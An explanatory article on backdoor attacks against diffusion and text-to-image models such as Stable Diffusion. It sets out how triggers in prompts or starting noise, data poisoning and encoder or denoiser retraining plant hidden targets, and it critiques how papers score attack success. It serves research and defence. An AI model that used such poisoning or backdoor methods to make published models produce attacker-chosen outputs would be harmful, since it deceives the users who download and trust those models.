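# Backdoor attacks on diffusion and other generative models: reported success rates and why they differ

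## How a diffusion model makes an image, and where a backdoor can be put

A backdoor attack changes a generative model so that it produces an output chosen by the attacker, called the target, whenever a hidden signal, called the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the model behaves as usual. Researchers first studied such attacks mostly on classifiers, which sort images or texts into fixed categories. Since 2022 they have also built them for diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of triggered generations that show the target. Published rates range from near zero to 100%, sometimes for the same method. Some of that variation comes from which part of the generator the attacker changed.

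### Removing noise

Many later papers build on the method that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) described in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training starts from real images and ruins them with Gaussian noise, which means random values from a bell curve, independent for each pixel. The noise grows over T steps, but nobody has to add it one step at a time, because a single formula gives the noisy image at any step:

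```
x_t = sqrt(ā_t)·x_0 + sqrt(1 − ā_t)·ε
```

Here x_0 is the clean image, with pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1, ε is an image of pure noise of the same size, and x_t is the mixture at step t. The number ā_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. Each step has a small noise variance β_t, and ā_t is the product of (1 − β_1), (1 − β_2) and so on up to (1 − β_t). Ho and colleagues used T = 1,000 steps and increased β linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With this schedule, the image has a weight of about 0.28 in the mixture at step 500, and the noise has a weight of 0.96. At step 1,000 the image's weight is about 0.006, so x_T is almost pure noise.

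The denoiser is a network, ε_θ, where θ stands for all its learned weights. It receives x_t and the step number and returns an estimate of the noise ε. Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input to a coarse grid and then expands it back to full size. Training adjusts θ to make this loss small:

```
L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² ]
```

E means the average over randomly drawn training images, steps and noise. The double bars with the square mean the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate, summed over all pixels.

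Image generation starts from pure noise, x_T, and runs the process backwards. At each step the denoiser estimates the noise, and the sampler, the procedure that runs the denoiser, subtracts a scaled part of the estimate and adds a little fresh randomness. The sampler has no learned weights of its own, so a user can replace it without retraining. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, describe the best-known alternative, DDIM, which uses the same training loss but skips steps, making it faster at some loss of quality. A success rate therefore applies to a specific combination of denoiser and sampler, and a paper that tests only one sampler doesn't show how well the attack works with others.

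An unconditional diffusion model takes noise and returns an image that resembles its training data, but the user can't request a particular image. The starting noise is the only input that a user or an attacker can alter, so the trigger has to go there.

### One prompt through Stable Diffusion

A text-conditioned model takes a second input, a text prompt. One such model is Stable Diffusion, which follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). The example prompt in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* is "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars".

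The tokenizer first splits the prompt into words and word fragments, called tokens, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The text encoder then turns those numbers into vectors, one per token. It processes the tokens together, so one added token can also change the vectors of other words. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, the encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a network that OpenAI had trained to match captions with pictures. Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder and denoiser together, but Stable Diffusion's developers used the already trained CLIP encoder and kept it fixed. The encoder is therefore a replaceable part with its own publisher. For example, Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* loads the tokenizer and text encoder from OpenAI's files and the denoiser and image decoder from CompVis'.

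The denoiser does not work on pixels here. During training an image encoder compresses each picture by a factor of eight per side, so that a 512×512 colour image of 786,432 values becomes a 64×64 grid with four values per cell, or 16,384 in all. This compressed version is the latent, z. The noising formula stays the same with z in place of x, and the loss gains one argument:

```
L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖² ]
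```

The prompt is y, and τ(y) is the set of vectors that the text encoder makes from it. The text enters the denoiser through cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues placed at intermediate layers of the U-Net:

```
Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / sqrt(d))·V
Q = W_Q·φ(z_t)     K = W_K·τ(y)     V = W_V·τ(y)
```

φ(z_t) is the denoiser's internal representation of the noisy latent, with one row for each location in the picture. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned weights, and d is the length of the vectors under comparison. Each location has a query (its row of Q), and each token has a key and a value (its rows of K and V). Multiplying queries by keys gives every location a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The location then receives the token values mixed in those proportions. In this way "horse" can dominate one region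 of the picture and "mars" another.

Two sampler settings matter for later comparisons: the number of steps and the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the text steers the result. CompVis evaluated its checkpoints (saved versions of the model's weights) with 50 steps and guidance scales from 1.5 to 8. After the last step, the image decoder expands the latent into pixels.

An attacker can put a backdoor in several parts of the pipeline. Retraining the text encoder can make a prompt containing the trigger produce nearly the same vectors as a prompt for the target. The unmodified denoiser will then draw the target, as *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) explains in its account of earlier attacks. Changing W_K and W_V alters the link between text and image but leaves the encoder clean. Retraining the whole denoiser can tie a trigger in the text or the noise directly to an output. The image decoder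 is a less natural place for a text trigger because it receives only the finished latent, not the prompt.

### What a backdoored generator has to do

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of attacks on diffusion models, write the attacker's aim as one objective with three parts:

```
L = α·L_text + β·L_noise + γ·L_utility
```

Here β is a weight, unrelated to the β in the noise schedule. L_text is the squared difference between the image that the backdoored model makes from a triggered prompt and the image that the attacker wants. L_noise is the same difference for images made from triggered noise. L_utility compares the backdoored model with the clean one on inputs without a trigger. In this literature, utility means how well the model still works on such inputs. An attack that ruins utility fails even at a success rate of 100%, because nobody would keep the model.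 For unconditional models α is zero, and most attacks on text-to-image models set β to zero.

The poison rate is the share of training or fine-tuning examples that the attacker has altered. A 5% rate on a set of 50,000 images means 2,500 altered images. Some attacks edit the weights directly and use no training data, so they have no poison rate.

Triggers and targets vary widely. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), a paper on defences, includes three examples among its test cases. Both an invisible zero-width space and the sentence "I like this photo." put a patch on the image, while the phrase "beautiful dog" turns the dog into a zebra. An ordinary user could type "beautiful dog" without knowing it was a trigger.

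This variety is the main difference from a backdoored classifier. A classifier for ten kinds of object has ten possible answers. If the attacker wants every picture with a yellow sticker to be labelled "ship", two researchers with the same outputs will count the same number of successes. A generator's output is a picture, which a person or a program has to judge. Suppose the target is a zebra, and the prompt "a beautiful dog on a beach" gives a zebra in a field or a dog with stripes. The first picture contains the target but not the beach, and the second might pass one judge and fail another. The choice of judge can therefore change the measured success rate considerably.

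Lin and colleagues sort the targets into five types: a fixed image, a patch on an otherwise normal image, an added object, a replaced object and an added style. Success is generally easier to judge for a fixed image than for the other types, because one can measure the output's pixel error against the original, but even this is less clear-cut than checking a classifier's label. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026), which proposes a way to detect inputs that contain a trigger, also describes the threat as control over objects, attributes and styles, not just labels. A "90% success" rate on its own is therefore less informative for a generator than for a classifier.

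### FID, the usual measure of utility

Most papers report utility as the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. One runs a set of real images through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and keeps the values from its last pooling layer, 2,048 per image, in place of the label. From these one computes a mean vector m_w and a covariance matrix C_w, which records how the values vary together. The same procedure on generated images (Heusel and colleagues used 50,000) gives m and C, and the distance is

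```
FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2·(C·C_w)^(1/2))
```

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term compares the averages of the two sets and the second their spread. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. When Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of faces with blur, noise or black rectangles, the FID rose steadily with the damage.

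However, FID values from different papers are hard to compare. Ho and colleagues got 3.17 for their model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, when they measured against the training images, and 5.24 against the test images. FID also depends on the number of images. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) compared CIFAR-10's real training photographs with its real test photographs and still got an estimate of about 8.1 at 10,000 images, with the value falling as the sample grew. Real photographs thus scored worse than Ho and colleagues' generated ones, which can only be an effect of the estimation. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) still treats this bias as a well-documented fault of benchmarks. Comparing a clean and a backdoored model at the same sample size helps, though *Demystifying MMD GANs* warns that the bias can differ between pairs of image sets. A gap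 of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor has harmed or improved the model.

Researchers compute this FID on images made without the trigger. A good value shows that the model still behaves normally without the trigger, but not whether it has a backdoor.

### What the attacker controls

Truong and colleagues give two reasons why diffusion models are exposed to backdoor attacks. Developers train them on data from many open sources, and people share the finished models on public platforms such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a version.

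The weakest attacker can only place altered images or captions where somebody else will collect them. This attacker cannot change the loss function or the length of training, and can only hope there are enough poisoned examples to affect the model. Among the nine attacks in *BackdoorDM*, Lin and colleagues identify BiBadDiff as the one that follows this classic pattern and poisons only a small portion of the dataset.

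An attacker who controls the whole training or fine-tuning run has far more power than one who can only plant data. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, assume an attacker who may add training samples, rewrite the loss, choose the learning rate and start from a public checkpoint. The attacker then publishes the resulting model. A user downloads it, computes measures such as the FID, and accepts the model if the values match the description. Chou and colleagues defend this scenario as realistic by pointing to Waifu Diffusion, a third-party version of Stable Diffusion that people already used. Under these assumptions, the attacker sets the poison rate and can raise it freely, though the model may lose some utility. A 10% poison rate is therefore much harder to reach for an attacker who can only plant data.

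Other attackers don't train the generator and only alter existing weights. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) assumes an attacker who can fine-tune one or more text encoders but has no access to the rest of the pipeline or to the encoders' original training data. Once the model is in use, this attacker can only add the trigger to a prompt. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) objects that earlier methods all require the victim to download a compromised base model. Its own attack puts the backdoor in an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users load on top of a base model they already trust. The objection seems fair for users who get their base model from its original developer, but weaker for the many who download modified versions. *Awakening the Hydra* questions the assumption that there is only one attacker and that the model stays unchanged after release. Many people modify public models, and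 a second backdoor may interfere with the first.

The last kind of attacker controls the software around the model. The *stable-diffusion-v1-4* repository on Hugging Face has separate folders for the tokenizer, text encoder, U-Net, image decoder, scheduler (the sampler's settings) and safety checker (a filter for finished images). An attacker who supplies the program that joins these parts could rewrite prompts before they reach the encoder, or return a stored picture. This could achieve a 100% success rate without changing any weights, so readers could learn almost nothing about the model from that rate.

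### The recurring test beds

The same few datasets and models return throughout the literature:

- CIFAR-10 is a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, each only 32×32 pixels. Attacks on unconditional models usually start here, often from a public checkpoint of Ho and colleagues' design.
- CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. Chou and colleagues used the high-quality version, CelebA-HQ, at 256×256 pixels, and a further version, CelebA-HQ-Dialog, serves for text-conditioned attacks.
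- MS-COCO is a set of everyday scenes with captions by human writers. Papers on text-to-image attacks use the captions as test prompts, with and without the trigger.
- LAION is a very large collection of images and captions from the web. It supplied Stable Diffusion's training data, and Lin and colleagues took a subset with high aesthetic scores to inject their backdoors.
- Stable Diffusion is the usual victim among text-to-image models, mostly in versions 1.4 and 1.5. Its weights are public, and its parts come apart easily.

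A "target" can be a fixed cat picture on a 32×32 model or a replaced dog in a COCO scene. Papers report success for both, but the attack has to do much more in the second case, because it must change the dog while the model still renders the rest of the caption correctly.

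## How success is scored, and what that does to the rate

Papers on backdoored generators measure success in several ways, so their rates are hard to compare. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *BAGM*, collected some of these rates in a table next to their own result. BAGM is a set of attacks that make text-to-image models put brands into their pictures. A prompt with the word "burger", for example, gives a McDonald's burger. The table includes three earlier backdoor attacks. Chou and colleagues' BadDiffusion and Chen, Song and Li's *TrojDiff* (2023) both hide the trigger in the starting noise, while BadT2I hides it in a prompt for Stable Diffusion. Vice and colleagues give these ranges:

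| Attack | Measure | Range | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Pixel error against the target picture | 0.0000119 to 0.158 | Lower |
| TrojDiff | Share that a classifier assigns to the target class | 0.793 to 0.996 | Higher |
| BadT2I | Share that a purpose-trained classifier flags | 0.601 to 0.988 | Higher |
| BAGM | Share that a general-purpose classifier assigns to the brand | 0.870 | Higher |

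These rows can't be sensibly ranked. BadDiffusion's numbers are errors, so 0.158 is its worst result. The other three are shares of successful images, but each was scored with a different classifier. The tasks also differ. BadDiffusion has to reproduce one fixed picture, TrojDiff any picture from a class such as horses, and BAGM a brand inside a scene. Vice and colleagues use the table to argue that the field needs standard measures, and it is good evidence for that. It can't establish their other conclusion, that their attack is comparable with the state of the art.

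The ranges depend on which results are included and whether they are averaged. The lower end of TrojDiff's range comes from a single trigger, but the upper end matches an average over two triggers (99.55%). The best single result in Chen and colleagues' tables is 99.8%. In their short training run of 20,000 steps, the attack never succeeded, so a range over all their experiments would start at zero.

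### Distance from a fixed picture

If the target is one fixed picture, the simplest score is the mean squared error, or MSE:

```
MSE = (1/n)·Σ (g_i − y_i)²
```

Here g_i is a pixel value in the generated image, y_i is the value at the same place in the target, and n is the number of values, which is 3,072 for a 32×32 colour image. Papers then average the error over many images; Lin and colleagues use 10,000. Two papers can report different errors for identical images if they use different pixel scales. A scale from −1 to 1 gives four times the error of a scale from 0 to 1.

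If pixel values run from 0 to 1, BadDiffusion's best error would mean a typical deviation of less than one of the usual 256 brightness levels, which is too small to see. Its worst error would mean about 100 levels. Because that error is an average, it could come from outputs that all miss the target or from a mixture of near-perfect copies and complete failures.

Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, report a second measure as well, the structural similarity index or SSIM, which dates from 2004. (TooBad is an attack that searches for a trigger that works with very little poisoned data.) SSIM compares the two images in small windows:

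```
SSIM = [(2·μ_g·μ_y + C1)·(2·σ_gy + C2)] / [(μ_g² + μ_y² + C1)·(σ_g² + σ_y² + C2)]
```

The means μ_g and μ_y are the average brightness of the window in the generated image and in the target. The variances σ_g² and σ_y² measure how much the brightness varies inside each window, and the covariance σ_gy measures whether the two windows vary in the same places. C1 and C2 are small constants that prevent division by zero. An image's score is the average over all its windows, and 1 is a perfect match.

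A success rate needs a yes or no for each image, and for a fixed target that means a cut-off:

```
ASR = (number of images with d(g, y) < c) / N
```

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images whose error, measured by a chosen distance, falls below a cut-off. Suppose that four outputs have errors of 0.001, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.2. The success rate is 25% with a cut-off of 0.01 and 75% with a cut-off of 0.05. Comparing two such rates therefore requires knowing both cut-offs. In their main text, Truong and Le describe a success only as a match "with low distance" and leave the exact criterion to an appendix.

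Even with a known cut-off, the success rate doesn't show how bad the failures are. In Truong and Le's experiments, two attacks had similar success rates, but their average errors differed by a factor of nearly eight. UIBDiffusion reached 74% on the usual kind of diffusion model, with an average error of 0.049. VillanDiffusion, a successor to BadDiffusion, reached 72% on a different kind, with an average error of 0.382.

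### When a black image scores well

An average error can also make a failed attack look like a success. Truong and Le ran VillanDiffusion and UIBDiffusion at poison rates of 3% and below, with a picture of a fedora as the target. The models returned black images with random artefacts, yet these images had an unusually low MSE and a high SSIM. Truong and Le treated these values as invalid and printed an X in their place. The success rates in the same rows, which were scored with a cut-off, were between 0 and 7% and correctly showed that the attacks had failed.

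Judging from the formulas, this can happen when much of the target is black, because a black output matches those parts exactly. Suppose that, on a 0-to-1 scale, 80% of the target's pixels are 0 and the rest are 0.5. An entirely black image then has an MSE of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. VillanDiffusion at a 5% poison rate had a higher average error, 0.083, but a success rate of 38%. A model that never drew such a target could therefore have a lower MSE than one that drew its target more than a third of the time.

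SSIM has the same weakness. In a window that is black in both images, every mean and variance is zero, so only the formula's constants remain and the score is exactly 1. A paper could guard against both effects by reporting the score of a plain black image alongside its results.

Clean diffusion models can also produce black output. *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on detecting backdoors, found that some inputs make a clean model return nearly identical images. These images are usually meaningless to a person, and pure black and random noise are typical examples. The paper's search for triggers therefore penalises outputs with extremely low or high entropy, a measure here of how varied the pixel values are. The detector then flags a model if the share of near-copies (cosine similarity above 0.9) among its outputs reaches 0.5. Jiang and colleagues say they chose both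 cut-offs from experience.

Attacks that add a trigger to the starting noise make it less like the Gaussian noise the model saw in training, so a clean model may produce a broken image. A fair baseline is therefore the clean model's score on triggered noise, since its score on ordinary noise could miss this effect.

### Letting a classifier decide

If the target is a class of images, there is no single picture to compare with. Chen and colleagues instead pass each output through an image classifier f and count how often it returns the target label:

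```
ASR = (number of images with f(g) = target class) / N
```

The cut-off here is implicit, since the target label only has to be the most probable one. With ten classes, a probability just above 10% can in principle be enough.

In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the target was the horse class of CIFAR-10. The classifier, a standard image-recognition network called ResNet18, correctly labelled 93.4% of all CIFAR-10 test photographs but only 90.0% of those showing horses. A generator that drew a realistic horse every time would therefore score about 90%. The attack scored 90.1% with one trigger, so the classifier's mistakes may account for all of the apparent failures.

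In another experiment, the target was the digit eight from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A separate classifier recognised 99.4% of the real eights. The attack's success rates were higher for eights than for horses, but about nine points of that gap could come from the difference between the two classifiers alone.

The score for the eights has a different weakness, because Chen and colleagues trained that classifier on digits and it can only output digits. It would label even a photograph of a truck as a digit, sometimes an eight. A success rate for the clean model would show how often this happens, but those cells are empty in the tables.

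Chen and colleagues partly make up for this with a second measure, attack precision, which is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real target images. For real eights at the size of the CelebA pictures, it is 77.2%. In one experiment at that size, the classifier labeled 98.3% of the outputs as eights, but the attack precision was 62.8%, so a fair number of the outputs were probably unlike the eights in MNIST.

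On CelebA, the attack's success rate could exceed the rate at which the classifier recognised real images. The target was smiling faces with heavy make-up and a slightly open mouth. The classifier recognised 89.6% of the real photographs in this group and 96.9% of the outputs from one version of the attack. Chen and colleagues infer that the outputs resemble the training photographs more closely than the test photographs do. That is plausible, because a generator may favour typical faces and leave out difficult ones. It also means a high rate partly reflects how typical the images are.

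BadT2I also uses classifiers to measure its success rates, with a separate yes-or-no classifier trained for each of its three kinds of target. Lin and colleagues criticise this approach as slow and inflexible. The classifiers also have different errors, so comparing the three rates is risky even within one paper.

EvilEdit, another attack on Stable Diffusion, measures success with a ready-made classifier, a vision transformer (ViT). Lin and colleagues object that the classifier's labels are often narrower than the target. It may label a cat as a tabby or a Persian, for example. When they use a ViT, they collect all the labels that fit the target and accept any of them, so the success rate depends partly on how broad that list is.

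### Two scorers, the same images

Vice and colleagues scored each image twice. They first used an unmodified CLIP ViT-L/14 to classify the image as the plain object, the brand, or anything else. With only three options, the brand can be the top choice with a probability just above one third. They then used BLIP to caption the image and counted it as a success if the caption contained the target.

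```
ASR by classifier = (images that CLIP assigns to the brand) / N
ASR by captioner  = (images whose caption contains the brand) / N
```

The attack on Stable Diffusion's text encoder had a success rate of 0.879 when scored by the classifier and 0.394 when scored by the captioner, so the choice of scorer determines whether the attack appears to succeed most of the time.

CLIP chooses from a short list that already contains the brand, while BLIP has to produce the brand name unprompted, in a caption as long as the original prompt. Vice and colleagues also set BLIP to choose only the most probable word at each step. BLIP was trained on COCO captions, so it may well write "a cup of coffee on a table" for a picture of a Starbucks cup. CLIP might assign a green and white cup with no logo to Starbucks. The share of images with a recognisable logo probably lies between the two rates. Having people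 count those images could narrow the range, but Vice and colleagues consider human evaluation potentially subjective or biased and propose automatic measures instead.

The gap between the scorers also varies. In one attack on DeepFloyd-IF, another text-to-image model, the classifier gave a success rate of 0.668 and the captioner gave 0.078. The scorers can also rank attacks differently. Of the three attacks on Kandinsky, the one on the denoiser had the lowest rate by classifier (0.598) and the highest by captioner (0.290). So no fixed factor could convert one kind of rate into the other.

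Vice and colleagues add three measures, all computed with CLIP. Confidence is the average probability that CLIP gives to the brand, with no yes-or-no decision. Robustness is the share of images that CLIP assigns to either the plain object or the brand, so it drops when images show neither. Change in utility is measured on prompts without a trigger. It is the difference between the clean and backdoored models in the average probability that CLIP gives to the prompt as a description of the image.

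### What the scorer finds without a backdoor

A clean model sometimes draws a branded cup by itself, and a classifier sometimes sees a brand where there is none. Both raise the success rate without any help from the attack. The clean-model rate measures this. Vice and colleagues' main table doesn't list it, but it does give each classifier rate as a multiple of the clean model's. Dividing the rate by the multiple recovers the baseline:

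```
Stable Diffusion   0.8787/6.15 = 0.143   0.7567/5.30 = 0.143   0.4722/2.30 = 0.205
Kandinsky          0.6983/4.19 = 0.167   0.6866/4.12 = 0.167   0.5984/3.59 = 0.167
DeepFloyd-IF       0.8751/3.99 = 0.219   0.7140/3.25 = 0.220   0.6678/3.04 = 0.220
```

The clean models thus already score about 14%, 17% and 22%. Eight of the nine multiples fit these baselines. The ninth, 2.30, implies a baseline of 20.5% for Stable Diffusion instead of 14%, and is probably a mistake. If 2.30 is the increase over the baseline, the full multiple is 3.30, and 0.4722/3.30 gives 0.143, which matches the other two attacks on Stable Diffusion. The confidence values support this reading, because subtracting the reported increases gives a clean-model confidence of 0.237 for all three attacks.

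The best attacks on DeepFloyd-IF and Stable Diffusion scored nearly the same, 0.875 and 0.879, but the first score is four times its baseline and the second more than six times. Vice and colleagues write in their abstract that the backdoors increase the bias towards the target "by more than five times the usual". That is true of two of the nine attacks, both on Stable Diffusion.

The same method gives a robustness of about 0.75 for the clean Stable Diffusion and Kandinsky models. In roughly a quarter of their images, CLIP detected neither the burger, coffee or drink from the prompt nor the matching brand. Either the models often omitted the object or made it very small, or CLIP often failed to detect it. Robustness rose after every attack, so the backdoors seem to have made the object more prominent as well as adding the brand.

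If the clean-model rate and the real-image rate are both available, one can roughly correct a success rate for the scorer's errors. Let A be the published rate, b the clean-model rate, r the real-image rate and s the share of triggered images that the backdoor really turned into the target. Then

```
A = s·r + (1 − s)·b,   so   s = (A − b)/(r − b)
```

The formula assumes that generated targets are as easy to recognise as real ones, and that images the backdoor doesn't affect are like those of a clean model. For TrojDiff's horses, r is 0.90 and b should be about 0.10, because a tenth of CIFAR-10's pictures are horses. The lowest published rate, 79.3%, then becomes about 87%, and 90.1% becomes practically 100%. But for the 96.9% on CelebA, the formula gives more than 100%, so the first assumption must fail there, which would happen if the generated faces are unusually typical.

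The formula also helps interpret the 0.870 that Vice and colleagues chose for their comparison table. That experiment used meaningless strings as triggers, such as "C47" in place of "cat" to call up McDonald's. Nothing obvious would lead a clean model to draw McDonald's for "C47", so the baseline should be close to zero. The experiment with ordinary words scored 0.879 with a baseline of 0.143, and the formula reduces that score to about 0.86, even if CLIP recognises every real brand photograph. The 0.870 is based on 1,600 images, so chance alone could move it by about 1.6 percentage points either way. The two experiments therefore give much the same result.

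### Yes-or-no questions, and the rest of the picture

A classifier that looks for a cat doesn't check whether the beach from the prompt is still there. One measure that takes the whole prompt into account is the target CLIP score, which Lin and colleagues and several earlier papers report:

```
TCS = cos( CLIP(image from the triggered prompt), CLIP(target text) )
```

The cosine measures how closely CLIP's vectors for the image and the target text agree in direction. The target text is the prompt the attacker would have typed to request the picture openly, such as "a cat on the beach". The score needs no cut-off, but a low value can mean that either the cat or the beach is missing.

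Lin and colleagues separate the two using GPT-4o, a model that accepts both text and images. To measure the success rate, they give GPT-4o the image and the name of the target. It generates one question, such as "Does this image contain any cat?", and answers yes (scored 1) or no (scored 0). If the target is a patch, GPT-4o also gets the patch and checks whether it appears in the image. If the target is a style, the question is whether the image has that style, for example whether it is a black and white photo. The same method therefore works for several kinds of target without new training.

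The preservation rate, or PSR, covers the rest of the prompt. GPT-4o lists the other objects and details, turns each into a question and answers it:

```
PSR = (number of "yes" answers) / (number of questions)
```

For the prompt "a young man holding a cat on the street", with the cat as the object to replace, GPT-4o checks whether the image contains a man, a young man and a street. If the image shows an older man on a street, the answers are yes, no and yes, and the preservation rate (PSR) is 2/3. One attack in Lin and colleagues' benchmark had a success rate of 96.8% but a PSR of 5.5%, meaning it nearly always produced the target but lost almost everything else in the prompt.

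The PSR is fairly coarse for a single image. If the prompt is "three black dogs running on the beach" and the dogs are the object to replace, only the beach is left to check, so the score is either 0 or 1. Questions can also overlap. If the street scene has no man, both "man" and "young man" fail, and the same mistake counts twice. GPT-4o writes the questions, answers them and calculates the score in a single run, so an early misreading of the prompt can affect every later step.

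The gap is larger when the backdoor is meant to replace one object with another. If the attacker wants a cat in place of a dog, the success rate depends on whether the picture contains a cat. For the PSR, GPT-4o is instructed to leave the dog out of its questions. A picture with both animals can therefore score perfectly on both measures, even though the backdoor added the cat without replacing the dog.

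A ViT gives such a picture only one label, so the picture counts as a failure whenever that label is "dog". This may partly explain why success rates for replaced objects were higher when scored by GPT-4o than by the ViT for all five attacks in the benchmark, by as much as 24 points. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o using more of the image, while the ViT assigns it to a single predefined label.

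## Triggers in the starting noise

BadDiffusion and TrojDiff add a trigger, a fixed picture such as a grey box or a cartoon cat, to the random starting noise. The backdoored denoiser then turns the altered noise into the target. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) later extended BadDiffusion to more kinds of model and sampler.

A user who draws the noise at random will practically never produce the trigger, so the attacker must supply either the noise or a picture for the model to work on. Chou and colleagues tested the use of a supplied picture with inpainting, in which a model repairs a damaged picture. Their BadDiffusion model still repaired ordinary pictures but returned the target when the picture contained the trigger.

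### One formula for three attacks

Ordinary training mixes a clean image with noise. For a noise trigger, the attacker adds training examples with a third ingredient:

```
x_t = a(t)·y + b(t)·ε + c(t)·r
```

Here y is the target, ε is pure noise and r is the trigger picture. In the usual model, a(t) falls almost to zero by the last step T, so x_T is noise plus the trigger, the same input the attacker will later supply. Training on these examples teaches the denoiser to turn that input into y. The remaining examples are clean, with no trigger term, and training on them preserves the model's normal behaviour.

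The attacks choose different weights and train the denoiser to return different things:

| Attack | a(t) | b(t) | c(t) | What the denoiser should return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | sqrt(ā_t) | sqrt(1 − ā_t) | 1 − sqrt(ā_t) | ε + k(t)·r |
| TrojDiff, blended trigger | sqrt(ā_t) | γ·sqrt(1 − ā_t) | (1 − γ)·sqrt(1 − ā_t) | ε |
| VillanDiffusion | The model's own schedule | The model's own schedule | Rises from 0 to 1 | ε + k(t)·r, with k(t) adjusted to the sampler |

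In TrojDiff, γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the noise remains. Chen and colleagues used 0.6 for triggers that cover the whole picture. At step 500 of Ho and colleagues' noise schedule, BadDiffusion's mixture has weights of 0.28 for the target, 0.96 for the noise and 0.72 for the trigger. TrojDiff's corresponding weights are 0.28, 0.58 and 0.38.

For BadDiffusion, the extra term in the denoiser's answer has the weight

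```
k(t) = (1 − sqrt(1 − β_t))·sqrt(1 − ā_t) / β_t
```

which is 0.48 at step 500 and 0.50 at step 1,000. The denoiser thus learns to report about half of the trigger as if it were noise. The sampler subtracts whatever the denoiser reports, so the trigger disappears along with the noise and the target remains. The sampler itself needs no change.

TrojDiff trains the denoiser to predict the usual noise, ε, so the denoiser's estimate doesn't contain the trigger. Instead, an altered sampler subtracts the trigger and scales the noise by γ at every step. TrojDiff assumes that the user generates images with the normal sampler and that the attacker switches to the altered one to activate the backdoor. Its published rates therefore apply only if the attacker controls the sampling software as well as the weights. The altered sampler contains the trigger, but the information about the target is in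 the weights.

### How BadDiffusion's error falls with more poisoned data

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public CIFAR-10 model for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. They used two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, each 14×14 pixels. The five targets were a shoe, a hat, a square in the corner, and the trigger's own pattern either in the same place or shifted towards the upper left. For each of the ten combinations they generated 10,000 images from triggered noise and averaged the results over three training runs. The ranges below cover all ten combinations:

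| Poison rate | Pixel error (MSE) | Structural similarity (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 0.106 to 0.338 | Below 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.051 to 0.166 | 0.27 to 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.0026 to 0.0095 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.000012 to 0.00071 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.0000033 to 0.000024 | 1.00 |

At 5%, the errors in the table are still 30% to 68% of the clean model's errors for the same targets. That makes it hard to accept Chou and colleagues' conclusion that 5% is enough for an effective backdoor in most of these combinations.

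These figures give a rough success rate if we assume that every output is either a perfect copy of the target or a miss like the clean model's. The errors then imply that 32% to 70% of the outputs were copies. The clean model's SSIM is almost zero, so the SSIM values can be read directly as success rates, which range from 27% to 65%. The two estimates are within 11 percentage points of each other for each of the ten combinations, which fits a mixture of copies and misses. So at 5% the backdoor probably worked about half the time. At 10% it worked nearly always, and at 20% the remaining error was too small to see.

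The results at 5% are also unstable. With the grey box as trigger and the hat as target, one table in the paper gives an error of 0.158 after 50 epochs, and another gives 0.074 for what appears to be the same experiment. By SSIM, the share of copies would be 31% in the first case and 68% in the second.

The length of training matters as much as the poison rate. Chou and colleagues also recorded the error every ten epochs, and they trained some models from scratch for 400 epochs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one can work out how many altered images each model had seen, counting repeats. All of these runs used the grey box:

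| Poison rate | Epochs | Altered images seen | Error, corner square | Error, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 25,000 | 0.105 | 0.211 |
| 20% | 10 | 100,000 | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 5% | 50 | 125,000 | 0.046 | 0.074 |
| 20% | 20 | 200,000 | 0.039 | 0.0071 |
| 50% | 10 | 250,000 | 0.0029 | 0.00073 |
| 20% | 30 | 300,000 | 0.0050 | 0.00064 |
| 20% | 50 | 500,000 | 0.00018 | 0.000011 |
| 5%, from scratch | 400 | 1,000,000 | 0.000046 | 0.0000032 |

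The error follows the number of altered images seen much more closely than it follows the poison rate, with some exceptions. At a 50% rate, for example, the error for the corner square rose from 0.0029 to 0.0070 between epochs 10 and 20. The last row shows that a 5% rate can produce a nearly perfect backdoor if training goes on long enough. The claim that 5% suffices is therefore right for long training but doubtful for the short fine-tuning that Chou and colleagues recommend. The long training also reduced utility, with an FID of 18 compared with 8.5 to 10 for the fine-tuned models.

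For the larger faces of CelebA-HQ, they fine-tuned a public model for 100 epochs and judged a 20% rate sufficient. It was sufficient in their main example, where glasses trigger a cat and the error fell from 0.385 in the clean model to 0.0033. In a second example, where the grey box triggers the hat, the error fell only from 0.252 to 0.066, and the attack needed a 30% rate to reach 0.001. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

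### Why a larger trigger is easier to learn

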